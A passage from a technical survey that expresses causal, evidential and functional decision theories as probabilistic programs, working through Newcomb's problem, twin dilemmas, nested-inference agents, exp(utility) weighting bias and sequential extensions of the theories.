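In the twin program, this search compares 10 with −5 and chooses cooperation. Some supporters of FDT conclude that the theories really disagree about which edits the environment permits. On this view, a user of CDT has added a line, after the predictor's call, that lets the agent override its policy. A cosmic ray could have this effect by flipping a bit in the hardware of an agent about to take one box. If the predictor had not foreseen the ray, the agent would leave with $11. Two-boxing would be right if agents could make such unforeseen changes at will, and one-boxing would be right if they could differ only in the policies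 that the predictor runs.

This view requires each side to state exactly what it is changing. But it misdescribes causal decision theorists who redefine the policy after the prediction, because their account doesn't involve a cosmic ray. Two people could also agree on every line of program (c) and on what every player will win, but disagree about which line a choice changes, since the program permits either edit.

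The search also works only if the program marks every use of the agent's code. Suppose a different programmer wrote the twin's code, and it has its own name but always returns the same move as the agent's. Replacing `policy` would then leave the twin unchanged. Dai anticipated this and wanted an agent to count the effects of its output on any logically equivalent subroutine. The agent must then work out which subroutines are equivalent, a task Dai left to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". *Embedded Agency* describes the general problem of an agent whose world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces" and who isn't told where each one begins and ends.

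Writing the twin as a separate program also creates a problem that a shared policy avoids. Another agent could have had different code, so we can supply a different policy to the environment without supposing anything impossible. But if the twin's program is fixed, asking what it would return if the agent's equivalent program returned something else requires supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz notes that there is no good model of such suppositions, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs one, along with a measure of similarity between algorithms.

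MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever an ordinary one does not, and omit it wherever an ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in both countries, but the same function in different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad. The machines' internal workings don't determine which description is correct.

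MacAskill also points out that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm at all. For example, a predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Program substitution then does not change the prediction, so it recommends taking both boxes, although the case for one-boxing does not seem to depend on how the predictor works. If we gradually turned a crude statistical process into a simulation of the agent, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse FDT's recommendation.

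The values do not jump in this way when the agent is uncertain about the predictor's method. If the predictor may either run the policy or use nationality with the same accuracy, the arithmetic is the same as for a predictor that may be secretly watching the agent, and one-boxing becomes better once the probability that the predictor runs the policy exceeds 1/6. But this assumes that each possible predictor either runs the policy or does not, and MacAskill's objection concerns processes between those two cases.

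### Intervening on the decision rule in a graph

The choice between the two edits also appears in causal graphs. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which sets the variable's probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism of the decision $D$ is the decision rule $\tilde D$, which corresponds to the policy in program (c). In Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from $\tilde D$ to $D$ and another from $\tilde D$ to the mechanism of the prediction. The two edits are then

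$$E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D=d)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D=\tilde d)].$$

Intervening on $D$ cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the prediction stays the same. Intervening on $\tilde D$ leaves both outgoing arrows in place, so it changes both the decision and the prediction.

An experimenter could estimate the first quantity with the coin-toss test described earlier, and the second by randomly assigning decision rules before the predictor examines the agents.

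The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that "intervening on the policy" is still ambiguous. Suppose the twins share source code, but each has a separately compiled copy:

```
source      = uniform(cooperative, uncooperative)
own_policy  = compile(source)
twin_policy = compile(source)
```

Physically changing the agent's compiled policy does not change the twin's, so defection scores 7.5 and cooperation −5. Under FDT, the agent instead considers what would happen if the source code compiled differently everywhere, which gives cooperation 10 and defection −5. MacDermott and colleagues call the model used for this logical-causal and draw an arrow in it from the agent's policy to the twin's. An agent following a rule that intervenes on $\tilde D$ in an ordinary causal model takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against the twin. MacDermott and colleagues know of no way, even in principle,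 to learn the logical-causal arrows from observation and experiment.

Their version of FDT also ignores what the agent has observed, a feature called updatelessness. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the $10 box full. With the small stakes and 80% accuracy, a policy of taking only the $10 box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty earns 0.8 · $10 + 0.2 · $1 = $8.20 on average. Always taking both earns $3 on average. But once the agent has seen the $10, taking both boxes pays a dollar more.

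MacAskill gives a more vivid example of what can go wrong when a decision theory ignores observations. An agent must take one of two boxes, and the right one costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases forecast that the agent would take the right box, so it put a bomb in the left one. The agent can see the bomb. FDT still recommends the left box, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb there. If we replace the policy but add an OBSERVE line for the bomb, the only left-box runs that remain are those in which the predictor erred, so the agent pays the $100. The fatal advice therefore depends on both replacing the code and leaving out the observation.

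### Policies that toss a coin

The policies so far always return the same action. Now suppose the policy takes one box with probability q, and an otherwise perfect predictor makes its own call to it. The two calls toss separate coins. The predictor's call puts $10 in the closed box with probability q, and the agent's call collects the extra $1 with probability 1 − q, so the policy earns

$$10q+(1-q)$$

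dollars on average. At q = 0.5 this is $5.50.

Alternatively, the program could call the policy once, store the result and use it twice:

```
result     = policy()
prediction = result
choice     = result
```

With a shared coin, the prediction is always right, but the average payoff is still 10q + (1 − q), because the payoff is the sum of one amount that depends only on the prediction and another that depends only on the choice. Against a twin, sharing the coin does change the average payoff. It is 10q² − 5(1 − q)² with separate coins, because the payoffs from the two mismatched outcomes cancel, and 10q − 5(1 − q) with a shared coin. At q = 0.5, these averages are 1.25 and 2.5.

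Sharing the coin also changes EDT's advice to an agent that knows q. With separate coins, the agent's action reveals nothing about the box, so one-boxing is worth 10q dollars and two-boxing 10q + 1. With a stored result, the action shows whether the box is full, so one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing $1. Storing the result also adds a variable that an intervention can target. Overwriting `result` changes both the prediction and the choice, while overwriting `choice` changes only the choice.

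*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses the same $1 and $10 amounts, with a predictor that reads the policy's probability q of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy r forecasts one-boxing with probability q(2r − 1) + (1 − r). At 80% accuracy the policy earns an average of 3 + 5q dollars, so always one-boxing is best. One-boxing is better above 55% accuracy, the same threshold as for EDT, and at exactly 55% every q earns an average of $5.50. The paper's agent searches a grid of policies and consistently chose the best one in simulations.

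Randomizing can help if the predictor calls the agent's program several times. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations, each with its own coin, and predicts the majority result. An occasional two-boxing result is then usually outvoted, while the real agent sometimes also collects the smaller sum. In the small problem, the best policy takes one box about 98.3% of the time and earns roughly 0.8 cents more than $10. With a million dollars at stake, Neal finds a gain of eight cents. The gain would disappear if all the calls shared one coin.

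A predictor that can foresee the agent's coin toss is like one that shares the coin. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and waits in the predicted city. A traveller who chose by tossing a fair coin that Death could not foresee would survive half the time. Levinstein and Soares allow only a "pseudo-random" coin, which looks random to the traveller but not to Death, so the traveller always dies. An artificial agent could face either kind of predictor. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies games in which someone can simulate an AI agent but may be unable to predict its source of randomness.

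### An agent that cannot tell which call it is

The causal case for overriding only the agent's own call assumes that the agent knows which call is its own, which it does not in Neal's simulation argument. In program (c), overriding the predictor's call to return one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of $6. Overriding the real agent's call in the same way loses $1. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in the predictor's call or the real one, and wants the real agent to have the money. It then expects one-boxing to bring 0.5 · $6 − 0.5 · $1 = $2.50 more, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Replacing the policy gives twice that advantage, $5, because it changes both calls.

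Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, stress this difference, namely that an agent in the simulation argument influences either the choice or the prediction, but never both. They also show that it can be hard to settle how likely the agent should think it is to be the simulation. Suppose a predictor achieves 75% accuracy by tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails and filling the box at random on heads. If the agent keeps the probability of tails at one half and divides it equally between the simulation and the real agent, it is the simulation with probability 1/4. If it instead gives more weight to tails because it then faces the choice twice, the probability is 1/3.

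Cooper and colleagues prove that a generalized form of the second approach lets CDT endorse the policy that is best in advance, for a wide class of problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. Their proof assumes that the calls draw their actions independently once the policies are fixed, and they show that this assumption is necessary.

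## Writing the agent as an inference inside the program

The policies in program (c) are fixed functions such as `always_one`, which return an action without deliberation. A modeller can also write an agent that works out what to do. The agent's reasoning is then a complete conditioning problem that forms one step of a larger program. This is called nested inference.

### An agent that conditions on its goal

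*Inference about inference*, another chapter of Probabilistic Models of Cognition, introduces nested inference with the example of a factory. A machine makes widgets of varying quality, and a tester discards them until one exceeds a quality threshold. The tester's loop is rejection sampling, so a modeller can replace it with a step that samples a widget and conditions on its passing. This requires no new feature in Church, because the language can already express the computation behind conditioning, as Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum explain in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*.

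The textbook's agent works the same way. In the code below, `INFER` marks an inner problem, which returns one sample from the runs that satisfy its own OBSERVE lines.

```
choose_action(goal):
    INFER
        action  = action_prior()
        outcome = world(action)
        OBSERVE outcome == goal
        return action
```

Suppose Sally wants a cookie from a vending machine. Button a gives a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time, and button b does the reverse. With a uniform action prior, Sally presses a in 500 of 1,000 imagined runs and gets a cookie in 50 of them. She presses b in the other 500 and gets a cookie in 450. The OBSERVE line keeps the 500 runs that end with a cookie. Sally pressed b in 450 of those, so the function returns b with probability 0.9.

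The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the action's prior probability times its chance of success, whereas an agent that maximized its chance of a cookie would press b every time. The textbook calls the agent "soft-max optimal". A softmax agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values, and the label fits here if an action's value is the logarithm of its chance of success. The randomness is useful in models of people, who don't always pick the best option. To get a maximizing agent from the same code, the modeller can use a uniform prior and take the most probable action instead of sampling.

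### Recovering goals and beliefs from actions

An observer who sees Sally press b can work backwards to what she wanted:

```
goal   = uniform(bagel, cookie)
action = choose_action(goal)
OBSERVE action == b
```

She presses b with probability 0.9 if she wants a cookie and 0.1 if she wants a bagel, so the observer infers a probability of 0.9 that she wants a cookie. In this outer inference, called inverse planning, the observer works backward from the agent's action to her goal.

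Now suppose button b is broken and gives either food half the time. Pressing b still suggests that Sally wants a cookie, even though b no longer favours cookies. If she wanted a bagel, she would press b with probability 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, because a gives a bagel 90% of the time. If she wanted a cookie, she would press b with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. So if she presses b, the probability that she wants a cookie is 70%. If both buttons gave a cookie 90% of the time, we could not infer anything about which food she wants from her choice.

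Actions can also reveal what an agent knows. In another of the textbook's examples, the machine has one button. Sally can press it several times, but longer sequences of presses have a lower prior probability. The observer doesn't know how the machine works but assumes Sally does. If she wants a cookie and presses twice, the observer can infer that a single press probably wouldn't have produced one.

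The observer may instead know how the machine works but be unsure whether Sally does. Suppose she says she wants a cookie and then presses button a on the original machine. She would do this 10% of the time if she understood the buttons and 50% of the time if she thought they were random. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she understands the buttons falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

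In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman include systematic mistakes in the agent's code. One of their agents divides the value of a reward that is t days away by 1 + kt. It prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven, but if k is above 1/7, it will take the $70 once the seven days have passed. An observer who assumes that people have no such bias may misread what they value. Evans and colleagues therefore infer an agent's utilities, its discounting and the randomness of its choices together.

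### Agents that reason about each other

If `world` contains another agent, the first agent's inference has to include the second agent's inference. In the textbook's example, a teacher holds one of two dice and shows a learner one face so the learner can tell which die it is. The teacher chooses a face by imagining the learner's inference, and the learner interprets it by imagining the teacher's choice. Written this way, the two functions would call each other forever, so the textbook gives them a depth argument that falls by one each round. At depth 0, the learner assumes the teacher picked the face by rolling the die.

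Die A lands on green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.8. Die B lands on red, green and blue with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When the teacher shows green, a learner at depth 0 gives die B a probability of 0.6. At depth 1, this falls to about 0.42, because a teacher with die B could have shown red, which die A never lands on.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used the same kind of nesting in 2014 to model two people who want to meet but cannot phone each other. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, analyse a version in which Bob and Alice each go to the first of two bars 55% of the time by habit. To plan, Alice draws a bar for herself from her habit, draws one for Bob, and conditions on the two being the same. She then goes to the first bar with probability

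$$\frac{0.55\cdot 0.55}{0.55\cdot 0.55+0.45\cdot 0.45}\approx 0.60.$$

If Bob reasons this way about Alice, and she takes that into account, the probability rises to 0.65. Each further level of reasoning multiplies the odds by 11/9, so the probability is about 0.90 after ten levels.

Tolpin and Dobkin call this deliberation irrational because, if Alice only wants to meet Bob and knows that he prefers the first bar, even slightly, she should always go there. They attribute the problem to the program treating Bob's future choice as if Alice already knew it. The simpler cause is that Alice, like Sally, samples an action in proportion to its chance of success. If she took the most probable action instead, she would always go to the first bar.

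Their complaint does apply to a modeller who reads more than the action from the inner runs. Bob is at Alice's bar in every surviving run, so in the inner program they always meet. But if Bob actually follows his habit and Alice goes to the first bar 60% of the time, they meet only 51% of the time. In *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum call this bug "mind control" because the program behaves as if one agent could choose for both. The modeller can fix it by taking only Alice's action from her inference and drawing Bob's real choice separately.

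### Which decision theory the agent follows

The inner program contains only conditioning, which may suggest that its agent follows EDT. But no line of `choose_action` influences the line that draws the action. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a\mid \text{goal})\propto P(a)\,P(\text{goal}\mid a)=P(a)\,P(\text{goal}\mid \mathrm{do}(a)).$$

The last step holds because the action has no causes in the program, so it has no back-door paths. The agent ranks actions by their effects on the goal, as CDT recommends.

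The small Newcomb's problem shows this in a case where the two theories disagree. The predictor below runs a copy of the agent that reasons one level less deeply. The program turns dollars into a goal through an eleven-ticket lottery. Each dollar buys one ticket and the agent's goal is to win, so its chance of winning is proportional to its expected payoff.

```
agent(depth):
    INFER
        choice     = uniform(one, two)
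        simulated  = agent(depth - 1) if depth > 0 else uniform(one, two)
        prediction = simulated if flip(0.8) else other(simulated)
        payoff     = pay(prediction, choice)
        OBSERVE flip(payoff / 11) = true
        return choice
```

At depth 0, the closed box is full with probability 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $5 and two-boxing $6. The agent takes both boxes with probability 6/11. If it instead takes whichever action is more probable, it always takes both. A predictor that simulates this maximizing agent then fills the box with probability 0.2, so at depth 1 one-boxing is worth $2 and two-boxing $3. The values are the same at every greater depth.

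The predictor runs the agent's own reasoning, but the agent varies only the line that draws `choice`, so it never treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. The inner program doesn't evaluate program substitution, which would also change the predictor's call.

To make the agent evidential, the modeller has to link its action to the prediction inside its own model. The disposition from program (a) can provide the link:

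```
agent():
    INFER
        disposition = uniform(one, two)
        prediction  = disposition if flip(0.8) else other(disposition)
        choice      = disposition
        payoff      = pay(prediction, choice)
        OBSERVE flip(payoff / 11) = true
        return choice
```

Now one-boxing is worth $8 and two-boxing is worth $3, so the agent takes one box with probability 8/11, or always if it takes the more probable action. The agents differ only in their beliefs about where their actions come from. A textbook agent will also pet the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem, unless the parasite influences petting in its inner model.

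### Weighting whole runs by exp(utility)

All-or-nothing goals are often too crude, and the lottery works only for payoffs between fixed limits. A common alternative weights each run by the exponential of its utility. `WEIGHT w` multiplies a run's probability by w before rescaling. An OBSERVE line is the special case where w is 1 or 0.

The following program does this for a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1, so its expected utility is 0.1.

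```
action  = uniform(sure, gamble)
utility = 1 if action == sure else (10 if flip(0.1) else -1)
WEIGHT exp(utility)
return action
```

The sure option gets weight e, or about 2.72. The gamble gets the average of exp(utility) over its outcomes:

$$0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\,e^{-1}\approx 2203.$$

The program therefore takes the gamble about 99.9% of the time. A softmax agent should use the exponential of the *average* utility, which is $e^{0.1}\approx 1.11$ for the gamble, so it would take the sure payoff with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1.11), or about 71%.

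The program fails because the weight selects the gamble's result along with the action. The gamble pays off 10% of the time, but the winning runs carry more than 99.9% of the gamble's total weight. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the error always favours risky actions. The two calculations agree when each action has a certain outcome, so a modeller who tests the program only on such cases won't notice the mistake.

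In Newcomb's problem, this error can look like a change of decision theory. Suppose an evidential agent weights runs by exp(payoff in dollars) and the predictor has accuracy r. Runs with a full box contribute most of the weight, so one-boxing gets about $r e^{10}$ and two-boxing about $(1-r)e^{11}$. The agent therefore prefers one box only if r exceeds about 73%, while the correct threshold for EDT is 55%. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, the agent favours both boxes, as a causal agent would.

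Evans and colleagues avoid the error by computing the expected utility in a separate inner step:

```
action = uniform(sure, gamble)
eu     = EXPECTATION(utility given action)
WEIGHT exp(alpha * eu)
return action
```

The weight now depends only on the action, so it cannot favour lucky outcomes. The constant `alpha` sets how closely the agent maximizes. At 0 the agent chooses at random, at 1 it takes the sure payoff 71% of the time, and at 5 it does so about 99% of the time. The expectation is evidential if the inner step conditions on the action, and causal if it intervenes on the action.

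### Conditioning on a distribution

Tolpin and Dobkin use stochastic conditioning, which conditions a program on a variable having a whole distribution D instead of a single value. If D has density q, a setting x of the program's other variables receives the weight

$$p(y\sim D\mid x)=\exp\left(\int \log p(y\mid x)\,q(y)\,dy\right).$$

The average is inside the exponential, as it is in the repaired program.

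In the bar story, Tolpin and Dobkin describe Alice's wish to meet Bob by the probability that she would go to his bar if she knew where he was and had no other preference between the bars. Suppose this is 0.9. Bob goes to the first bar 55% of the time, so the weights for Alice's two options, including her own habit, are

- first bar: 0.55 · 0.9^0.55 · 0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.184
- second bar: 0.45 · 0.1^0.55 · 0.9^0.45 ≈ 0.121

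and she goes to the first bar about 60% of the time. A softmax agent would do the same if meeting Bob were worth ln 9, or about 2.2, and the first bar were worth 0.2 more than the second.

This resembles the earlier answer, but the two methods separate as the agents reason more deeply. Under ordinary conditioning, Alice's probability of choosing the first bar approaches 1. Under stochastic conditioning, it levels off at about 85% if Bob shares her preferences. When Bob strongly wants to meet Alice and she strongly wants to avoid him, Tolpin and Dobkin find that their choices keep swinging between the bars as the depth increases. The model's prediction then depends on the depth at which the modeller stops. (Agents that predict each other without any limit need another method.)

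Stochastic conditioning doesn't determine which decision theory an agent follows. Tolpin and Dobkin let Alice's belief about Bob depend on her own action only when he sees that action before choosing. Under this convention, an agent in Newcomb's problem has the same belief about the closed box whichever action it considers, so it favours taking both boxes. An evidential agent would need a different belief for each action, even though the predictor moves first.

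Tolpin and Dobkin also conjecture more broadly that preferences are naturally probabilistic and that rewards are an indirect way to describe them. For example, someone who eats eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest may be doing exactly what they want. EDT and CDT can also account for this by letting the utility of eggs depend on what the person ate yesterday. The example therefore supports describing preferences more carefully, but not abandoning maximization.

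### The cost and bias of nested sampling

Listing every outcome gives the inner expectation exactly, but large models require sampling. If each inference takes 100 samples, three nested levels take a million. In small discrete models, much of the nested computation is repeated. Stuhlmüller's *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs* describes an algorithm that merges identical subproblems and reuses their answers. With this algorithm, ten levels of reasoning for Bob and Alice take only about ten short calculations.

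Sampling also introduces a bias, because the exponential of a noisy average is too large on average. With one simulated outcome per run, the gambling program is the faulty one above and gambles 99.9% of the time. If it averages ten outcomes before taking the exponential, it gambles about 46% of the time. With 100 outcomes, it gambles about 30% of the time, close to the correct 29%. Adding more outer runs does not remove this bias if each run still averages only ten outcomes. In *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, Rainforth (2018) found that existing languages handled nesting in ways that gave inconsistent estimates, which need not converge to the right answer, and set out conditions under which different kinds of nesting do converge.

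In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) applied nested sampling to a chase through a map of Bremen. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view looks for a runner whose start and destination it doesn't know. For each route it considers, the chaser imagines several runners, each of whom imagines a simpler chaser and tries to stay out of its sight. The chaser plans again after every step.

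Seaman and colleagues ran 50 chases for each pairing of chaser and runner:

| | Runner ignores the chaser | Runner avoids the chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser expects a careless runner | 98% detected | 36% detected |
| Chaser expects an evasive runner | 98% detected | 56% detected |

Deeper reasoning helped the chaser against an evasive runner and did not hurt it against a careless one. But the gap between 36% and 56% is only about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain.

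They also divided a fixed budget of 2,048 imagined runners among different numbers of chaser routes, from 2,048 routes with one runner each to 4 routes with 512 runners each. Using fewer routes with more runners each generally produced fewer outlying estimates. But the estimates became less reliable when there were too few routes, for example 16 routes with 128 runners each. These tests took just over four million calls to the route planner.

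The chaser scores a route by averaging exp(reward) over the imagined runners. Seaman and colleagues contrast this with taking the exponential of the average reward, and note that their method gives an unbiased estimate of its target with any number of runners. But that target is wrong for an agent that should maximize expected reward. The chaser will overvalue routes with a small chance of a long sighting, just as the faulty program overvalues the gamble. The exponential of the average reward has the right target, but its estimates are biased for any finite number of runners.

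### Languages and generated programs for modelling agents

General languages such as Church and WebPPL, its JavaScript-based successor, treat an agent's choice like any other random draw, and this makes the mind-control bug easy to write. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, present memo, a language in which every choice belongs to a named agent. Suppose Zoe wants to avoid Ali, who goes to a bar near his work. A modeller might try to write her choice as

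```
Zoe: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=(b != Ali.b))
```

where `wpp` means "with probability proportional to". The memo compiler rejects this line, because Zoe doesn't know where Ali is. The modeller has to state what she believes about him and weight each bar by a probability that she can calculate:

```
Zoe: thinks[
    Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=1/dist(work, b))
]
Zoe: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=Pr[b != Ali.b])
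```

The error message appears because an agent must know any value it uses to weight its choice. This rule also guards against the exp(utility) error. Zoe does not know a utility that depends on Ali's location, so the modeller must average it over his possible locations before using it to weight her choice. The modeller can still make the error by taking the exponential before averaging, but no longer by forgetting to average. Zoe's choice is causal in this example because her belief about Ali is the same whichever bar she considers.

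The compiler turns models into array operations that can run in parallel on graphics processors. PyPI's page for *memo* reports models that run at least 3,000 times faster than earlier versions, and a 15-line program for planning under partial information that matches the speed of 200 lines of hand-optimized code. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, researchers at nine universities use the language.

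The modeller still has to write a program for each new situation. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong et al., 2025) automates this step with a system called LIRAS. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes one program for the environment and another for the agent. It also translates images of the agent's movements into a list of states and actions. A separate inference engine then infers the agent's goals, beliefs or costs from the actions. It models the agent's choices with a softmax of expected utility, with the average inside the exponential.

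Ying and colleagues compared the results with human judgments. One set of scenes shows a student looking for a food truck, and another shows an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table correlates people's average answers with those from LIRAS, from a version in which the language model replaces the inference engine, and from o3, a leading OpenAI reasoning model at the time.

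| What people judged | LIRAS | Without the inference engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Value of the packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Cost of the terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

The middle column suggests that most of the gain came from running the inference rather than from writing the programs. But the language model in LIRAS was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small one, and a stronger model might have reasoned better from the same programs. o3 did about as well as LIRAS on four of five sets of puzzles about players who collect keys to reach gems. LIRAS did clearly better on the fifth, where a key could open several doors, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.52 for o3.

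All these scenes are grids, and the written instructions list the available actions and state the rules. Ying and colleagues say that the system doesn't yet handle competition between agents well. A predictor would also be difficult to represent, because the environment program in LIRAS takes the agent's action as an input and calculates what happens next. The action can therefore change later states but is not evidence about earlier ones. Representing an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem would require an added link in the agent's own model between its action and the earlier prediction.

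## Extending the rules to repeated choice

Most of the agents so far made one choice and then collected a payoff. An agent that acts repeatedly must also predict its own later choices, and those choices may be evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues extended both rules to this setting and found two natural extensions of EDT but only one of CDT.

### A model that contains the agent

At each step t, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which fixes the utility $u(e_t)$ of that step. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy gives an action for every possible history. The environment draws a hidden state s once, at the start, and this state may influence every action and percept that follows. If $h_i$ is the history before step i, the agent's model μ factors as

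$$\mu(s,a_1e_1\dots a_ne_n)=\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i).$$

Any joint distribution factors this way, but Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to describe causes. Arrows run from the hidden state to every action and percept, and from each action and percept to all later ones, but never to anything earlier. Only causal decision theory uses this requirement.

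Everitt and colleagues call the model physicalistic, meaning that the agent is embedded in the environment it models. An embedded agent's action can be both a means to an end and evidence about the environment. In their example, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign of bad air in the room.

For example, in a two-day version of the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent meets a kitten each morning and finds out by evening whether it is ill. Each day the agent is ill lowers its utility by 10.

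```
parasite = flip(0.5)
pet_1    = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
ill_1    = flip(0.5) if parasite else false
pet_2    = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
ill_2    = flip(0.5) if parasite else false
```

### Uncertainty about one's own actions

The model must also give every action positive probability. Only EDT needed this for a single choice, but CDT needs it too when choices repeat, because on day two a CDT agent conditions on its history, which includes what it did on day one.

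*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) places a similar requirement, called a "grain of uncertainty", on agents that learn. A learner that weighs many hypotheses can easily meet it if one of them is that everything, including the agent's own behaviour, is uniformly random.

The agent's policy is still deterministic, but its model assigns probabilities to its actions, so an agent that never pets kittens has a model in which it pets the first one half the time. The environment runs the agent, so it could in principle contain all the agent's future actions. But in the accompanying code notebook, Leike and Everitt explain that the model should not simply contain the policy, because an agent that knew its next action could contradict that knowledge by choosing another. They suggest reading the action probabilities as partial information about the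 agent or, where there are several agents, as what the others believe about it. The mismatch between model and policy can also be realistic, since an environment that contains the agent might alter the agent's code and stop it from doing what it planned.

Spohn and Levi object to agents assigning any probabilities to their current options. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz calls this position the strong thesis. A weak thesis is only that agents do not give these options probability 0 or 1. The sequential model is consistent with the weak thesis but not the strong one.

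Spohn's argument for the strong thesis concerns betting. Suppose an agent values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6, and is offered a bet that gains it a net $2 if it takes one box. The agent should accept the bet and then take one box, for a total of $7. It should do so whether it has to stake $1 or $100 to gain the $2, so we can't infer from its willingness to bet how likely it thought one-boxing was. This is a good reason not to measure action probabilities by bets, but a weaker reason to deny that they exist. Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also defends probabilities for one's own options and suggests several theoretical uses for them.

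Rabinowicz points out that EDT might still work under the strong thesis if it takes the probabilities of outcomes given actions as basic and assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. That isn't possible here, because μ(s) and μ(a | s) together determine μ(a). But most defenders of the thesis apply it only to the choice the agent is making now, so they would still let an agent predict today what it will do tomorrow.

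### A fixed lifetime and plans that last

The agent cares only about the sum of its utilities up to a fixed step m, its lifetime. This keeps the sum finite and removes one cause of time inconsistency, in which an agent plans an action for a future situation but prefers a different action when the situation arises.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show how badly an agent with a sliding horizon can do. Their agent always looks two steps ahead. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. At the first step it decides to wait and collect the 2/3. At the second step the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives a total reward of zero.

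They also prove that such reversals are impossible exactly when, at every age, the agent's weights on future steps are proportional to the weights it put on those same steps at the beginning. A fixed lifetime of m steps meets this condition, since every step up to m always has weight 1 and every later step has weight 0. However, someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

Their theorem takes the probabilities of percepts as given, however, and an evidential agent's probabilities can depend on the plan it is evaluating. Everitt and colleagues therefore build time consistency into their definition of a good policy. Let $V^\pi(ha)$ be the value of taking action a after history h and following the policy π from then on. They call π optimal and time consistent if

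$$\pi(h)=\arg\max_a V^\pi(ha)$$

for every history h within the lifetime, including histories that the agent does not expect. To find such a policy, the agent can start with the last step, choose the best action after each possible history, and work backwards. It has to treat its later choices as settled, even if it would now like to make them differently.

### The three value functions

All three theories calculate values with the same recursion:

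$$V^\pi(ha)=\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl(u(e)+V^\pi(hae)\bigr),\qquad V^\pi(h)=V^\pi(h\,\pi(h)),$$

and the value is zero after step m. They differ in the probability p(e) of the next percept. Here $\pi_{t+1:m}$ stands for the part of the policy that covers the remaining steps.

| Theory | p(e) | What the agent does with its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential (SAEDT) | $\mu(e\mid ha)$ | conditions on the next action |
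| Policy-evidential (SPEDT) | $\mu(e\mid ha,\pi_{t+1:m})$ | conditions on the next action and all later ones |
| Sequential causal (SCDT) | $\mu(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))$ | intervenes on the next action |

At the last step there are no later actions to condition on, so the two evidential theories agree.

Take the policy of never petting a kitten. To predict illness on day one, the action-evidential theory adds `OBSERVE pet_1 = false` to the program. The policy-evidential theory adds `OBSERVE pet_2 = false` as well, and the causal theory overwrites the `pet_1` line. The results are

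| Theory | Probability of parasite | Probability of illness on day one | Value of never petting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | 20% | 10% | −1.64 |
| Policy-evidential | 5.9% | 2.9% | −0.59 |
| Causal | 50% | 25% | −4.17 |

We calculate the action-evidential value by working backwards from day two. If the agent falls ill on day one, it certainly has the parasite, and day two is worth 0.5 · (−10) = −5. If it stays well and again declines to pet, the probability of the parasite is 1/33, and day two is worth about −0.15. The whole policy is therefore worth 0.1 · (−10 − 5) + 0.9 · (−0.15), or about −1.64.

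### Conditioning on a plan

The policy-evidential agent uses tomorrow's action as evidence about tonight's health. Everitt and colleagues call this conditional "atemporal". The parasite influences both the earlier percept and the future action, but the action does not influence the percept.

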